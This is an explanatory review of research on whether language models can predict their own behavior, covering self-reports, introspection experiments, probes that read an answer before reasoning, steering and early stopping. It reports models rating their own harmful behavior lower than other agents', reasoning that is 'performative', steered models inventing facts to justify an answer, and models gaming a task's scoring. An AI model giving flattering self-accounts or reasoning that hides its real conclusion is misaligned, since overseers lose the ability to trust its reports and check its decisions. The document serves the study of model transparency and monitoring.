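| Forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | +0.04 |
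| The model describes AI agents in general, given the same description | +0.16 |
| The model describes itself after seeing its record in other situations | +0.19 |
| A different model reads the same record | +0.28 |
| The model describes itself after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model describes AI agents in general after seeing the items | +0.28 |
| Average of what other models say about themselves after seeing the items | +0.35 |
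| Average of how other models actually behaved | +0.53 |

Seeing the test items helped the models predict their behavior. Asking them about themselves rather than about AI agents in general made no clear difference, since the gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. Their answers also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behavior (+0.25) as with their own (+0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model asked about itself mostly describes a typical AI assistant.

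The models' forecasts of harmful behavior were about 15 percentage points lower when they were asked about "you" than when they were asked about AI agents in general. When a high score reflected well on them, they rated themselves higher than agents in general. The self-reports of the newer, larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were not significantly more accurate than those of the small models, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

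### Training a model on its own record

If a model forecasts its own behavior poorly, its developers could measure that behavior and train the model on the results. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using a measure of how readily each model agrees. The correlation between Llama's forecasts and its behavior rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

But the training also changed how readily the models agreed. Llama's behavior shifted by 0.27 and Gemma's by only 0.05, so after training, Llama's forecasts partly described its earlier behavior. The same problem arises when the friend's announcement changes what the woman does. Training reaches a fixed point only if the record still matches the model's behavior afterwards, and Gemma came close in a single round. A developer could measure a model like Llama again and retrain it, but the new record would help only if the behavior shifted less each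 time.

A second effect made the training look more successful than it was. Gemma's behavior had become more typical of AI models, which makes any generic forecast more accurate. Its self-reports about bias improved by 0.41, but Blandfort and Pawar put the gain in self-knowledge at 0.29 after subtracting this effect. The gains were also mostly limited to tasks similar to the training. Training Llama to predict its answers to single prompts hardly changed how well it described its habits; the correlation rose only from +0.18 to +0.19.

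### Do models know themselves better than outsiders do?

Binder and colleagues and Naphade and colleagues found that models had an advantage in predicting themselves, while Blandfort and Pawar found almost none. Researchers call such an advantage *privileged self-access*. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

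Song and colleagues were responding to a looser definition of introspection by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who required only that a model's report be accurate and that the state it describes help cause the report. Their counterexample is an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. The man can now say correctly that he has a fever, and the fever caused his answer, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

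In their own example, Comşa and Shanahan had a language model write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word, was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with four models and varied the request. The models nearly always said "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than guessing at either.

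Temperature is a hard test, though, because the software applies it after the network has calculated how likely each next word is. The network can therefore detect it only from the words already generated. By contrast, the network's own activations help produce an upcoming answer.

There is some evidence that models can detect what is in their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations while it processed an unrelated prompt. Lindsey then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

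Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-prediction. The experimenter put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident, but accepted it as its own if the experimenter had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations. It seems to have checked what it had been about to say. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are "highly unreliable", and the experiments didn't ask models to forecast a choice.

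Blandfort and Pawar offer a plausible hypothesis to explain the conflicting results. They propose that when a model is about to answer a particular prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer, so training only has to teach it to report that information. The activations for one prompt would not contain information about how often the model gives in to pressure across hundreds of conversations. They suggest testing this hypothesis with probes. If it is right, asking a model about its general character is a poor way to predict its behavior, but a forecast of one particular answer could still be useful.

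Privileged access matters most for deciding who should make the forecast. If an outsider can predict a model's answers equally well with the same amount of computing, the model has no special reason to forecast itself.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

A linear probe looks for the coming answer directly in the activations. In the version that Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, it works as follows:

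1. Give the model 500 yes-or-no questions and let it reason and answer each one.
2. For each question, record the activations at the last point before the reasoning starts, which is the colon in "Let's think step by step:". This gives a long list of numbers, or vector, x.
3. Average the vectors for the questions that the model ended up answering "yes", and do the same for "no". The difference between the two averages, w = μ(yes) − μ(no), is a direction that points from "no" toward "yes".
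4. For a new question, measure how closely x points in the direction of w. The closer it is, the more likely the final answer is "yes".

They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They tested five small models, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, on four tasks:

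| Task | AUC before any reasoning |
|---|---|
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning also helped the models most. Gemma 2 9B answered 65.4% of the logic questions correctly without reasoning and 89.6% with it. On the questions about social behavior, reasoning made the model slightly less accurate.

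Models that call tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, first have to decide whether to use one. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict this decision in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes' AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test questions. It fell early in the reasoning, then rose to almost 1 by the end. The probe's reading before the reasoning matched its reading at the end more than 80% of the time, so the early reading is a good forecast of the later one.

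### Has the model already decided?

A probe can predict a model's answer before that answer is settled, just as the woman's friend can predict her decision before she makes it. Cox and colleagues point out that their probes seem to pick up general ideas, such as "impossible", that happen to determine the answer. They ran several tests to see how much the reasoning mattered.

Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the previously correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the answers mostly didn't depend on the text. But when the replacement was mistaken reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, all five models changed more than half of their answers about anachronisms, even though the probe had predicted answers on that task almost perfectly. An answer that is easy to predict in advance can therefore still depend on what the model goes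 on to write.

The researchers also tried to change the answers by adding a multiple of the vector w to the activations at every step, a technique called *steering*. This changed more answers than adding an equally long vector in a random direction. The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. One model had correctly rejected a sentence in which Lionel Messi shoots a free throw. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases the model stated correct facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

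Cox and colleagues acknowledge that because they steered at every step, they may have pushed the model directly toward the final word "yes" or "no" without changing any earlier decision. Steering also had little success in the one reasoning model they tried.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with reasoning models. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions about tools, depending on the model and the test. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally responds that it can't play music. When steered strongly toward using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. A steering vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, which is good evidence that the original steering direction was related to using tools.

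These results show that the early signal can influence the choice. They don't show that the choice is final before the reasoning starts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured when a model's preference stops changing, without training a probe. At each point in a response, they calculated how likely the model was to continue with each possible answer, and took

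δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

Qwen3-4B answered questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, writing a few lines before each verdict. It counted as committed once δ favored its eventual answer by at least 2, or about 88% confidence, and did not switch sides again before the answer appeared. On average, it committed 17 to 31 tokens (words or parts of words) before the answer appeared.

On the basic version of the even-number question, the model committed to an answer after about 26 tokens and gave it after about 43, so it was uncommitted for more than half of the response. When the task was to pick the larger of two sums, it committed after only five or six tokens. This was the only task on which it made mistakes, getting 84% right. It committed to wrong answers in the same way as to right ones, and Zhang and colleagues stress that the signal tracks which answer the model will give,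 not whether that answer is correct.

### How often reasoning changes the answer

Another way to find out what reasoning adds is to interrupt it. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a model answer before it had done any reasoning and again after each sentence of its reasoning. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of cases on average. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens.

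The results behind this average vary widely between tasks. The table shows how often the model's provisional answer stayed the same throughout, ignoring switches that it soon reversed.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which tool to use | 99% | 100% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 73% |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 80% |
| Mathematics problems with numerical answers | 24% | 38% |

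These figures give a rough minimum for q, the probability that a forecast matches what the agent would conclude after deliberating. If the smaller model always gave its immediate answer, it would choose the same tool about 99% of the time, but it might give the same numerical answer on as few as a quarter of the mathematics problems.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) found a similar contrast in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The paper compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through the reasoning: using a probe, interrupting the model and making it answer, and having a separate language model check whether the reasoning so far had reached an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the separate model can, the reasoning model is writing out reasoning without revealing what it will conclude. The paper calls this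 performative reasoning.

On MMLU-Redux, multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe was accurate from the start and the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning was partly performative even on the graduate-level questions.

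A question's difficulty also depends on the model, because a model that can't recall a fact has to work toward it. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the answers to the recall questions were harder to predict at the start, and in the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance.

This pattern fits the proof that no shortcut can predict every decision faster than the decider makes it. But models could still skip some reasoning on hard questions. Datta and colleagues also tested models on GPQA-Diamond, problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The models changed their answers more often on these, but still wrote between 32% and 67% of their reasoning after the last change.

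### Stopping early

While a model is still reasoning, there is no way to be sure that its answer won't change again, so this unused reasoning is an upper limit on what stopping early could save. Stopping early in practice requires a signal that further reasoning is unlikely to change the answer. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to estimate how likely the provisional answer was to match the final one, and stopped the model when the estimate was high enough. This saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the mathematics problems, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about four points.

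Suppose computing costs $10 per million tokens. Stopping 500 tokens early then saves half a cent per answer. If it also leads to two extra mistakes in every 100 answers, it is worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than 25 cents. A wrong answer to a trivia question may cost that little, but bad advice on whether to move to another city for a job is unlikely to.

Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once a probe's confidence in the answer reached a set threshold. On the recall questions, a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's usual accuracy. On the science questions, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. (The paper's abstract gives the savings as up to 80% and 30%, respectively.) Linear probes failed at this task because no single token reliably carries the answer at every point in a long text, so Boppana and colleagues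 used attention probes, which learn which tokens to weight most.

Stopping when the probe is confident works much better than stopping after a fixed number of tokens, because the model can stop early on easy questions and continue on hard ones. In 215 of 522 recall questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step onward. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked less than half as often in these answers as in the others, which suggests that most of its apparent changes of mind were real.

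A probe can also estimate whether the answer will be right. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained one on mathematics problems and reached an AUC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. Part of this score came from telling easy problems from hard ones, since the AUC fell to 0.77 among easy problems alone and 0.72 among hard ones. This estimate could help a system decide whether to keep reasoning, start again or ask a person, though it doesn't reveal the answer itself.

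### Letting one model forecast another

Someone who wants to predict a model's behavior could ask a different model or look at how other models have behaved. In Blandfort and Pawar's table, other models' measured behavior was the best predictor, with an average correlation of +0.53. Using it doesn't require running the model being predicted, so it takes very little computation once the other models have been measured.

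Other models' behavior predicts a model's own behavior better when the models have more in common. The correlation was +0.89 for gaming the scoring of a task and +0.83 for getting questions right in different subjects. For following a company's policies while serving customers over many steps, it was −0.09, and self-reports were also uninformative, with a correlation of +0.01. When models differ this much, testing the model itself seems to be the only good option.

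Outsiders usually can't use a probe to forecast a single answer, because a probe needs the model's activations and companies that sell access to a model usually keep these private. A company can therefore often predict its own model's answer with less computation than a customer or a rival can.

### When an early reading is not enough

Reading a model's answer from its early activations is a poor substitute for reasoning when the answer depends on that reasoning, as in logical deduction, mathematics and graduate-level science. Written reasoning similarly helped the weaker models predict what other programs would do. In these cases the early activations don't yet contain a reliable answer, so a forecast of the model's conclusion has to wait until most of the reasoning is done.

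Even a confident prediction from the probe can be premature. One of the recall questions asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 initially leaned toward the answer that would be right in Python 2. After the model had gone through the options, the probe predicted that answer with 90% confidence. At step 38, the model took into account that the question was about Python 3 and switched to the correct answer. A rule that stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

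Developers also use the reasoning to check a model's behavior, but an early reading of the answer can't show whether the model reached it for acceptable reasons. The written reasoning isn't a complete record either. For example, the steered models made up facts to support an answer. But if DeepSeek-R1 had stopped before step 38, a reader would have had no sign that it had overlooked the version number.

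Stopping early can also make the probe harder to check. If the model stops as soon as the probe is confident, its answer always agrees with the probe, just as an agent that copies its forecasts always matches them. Here too, developers would need to let the model finish its reasoning on some randomly chosen questions, and to repeat these checks whenever further training changes the model.
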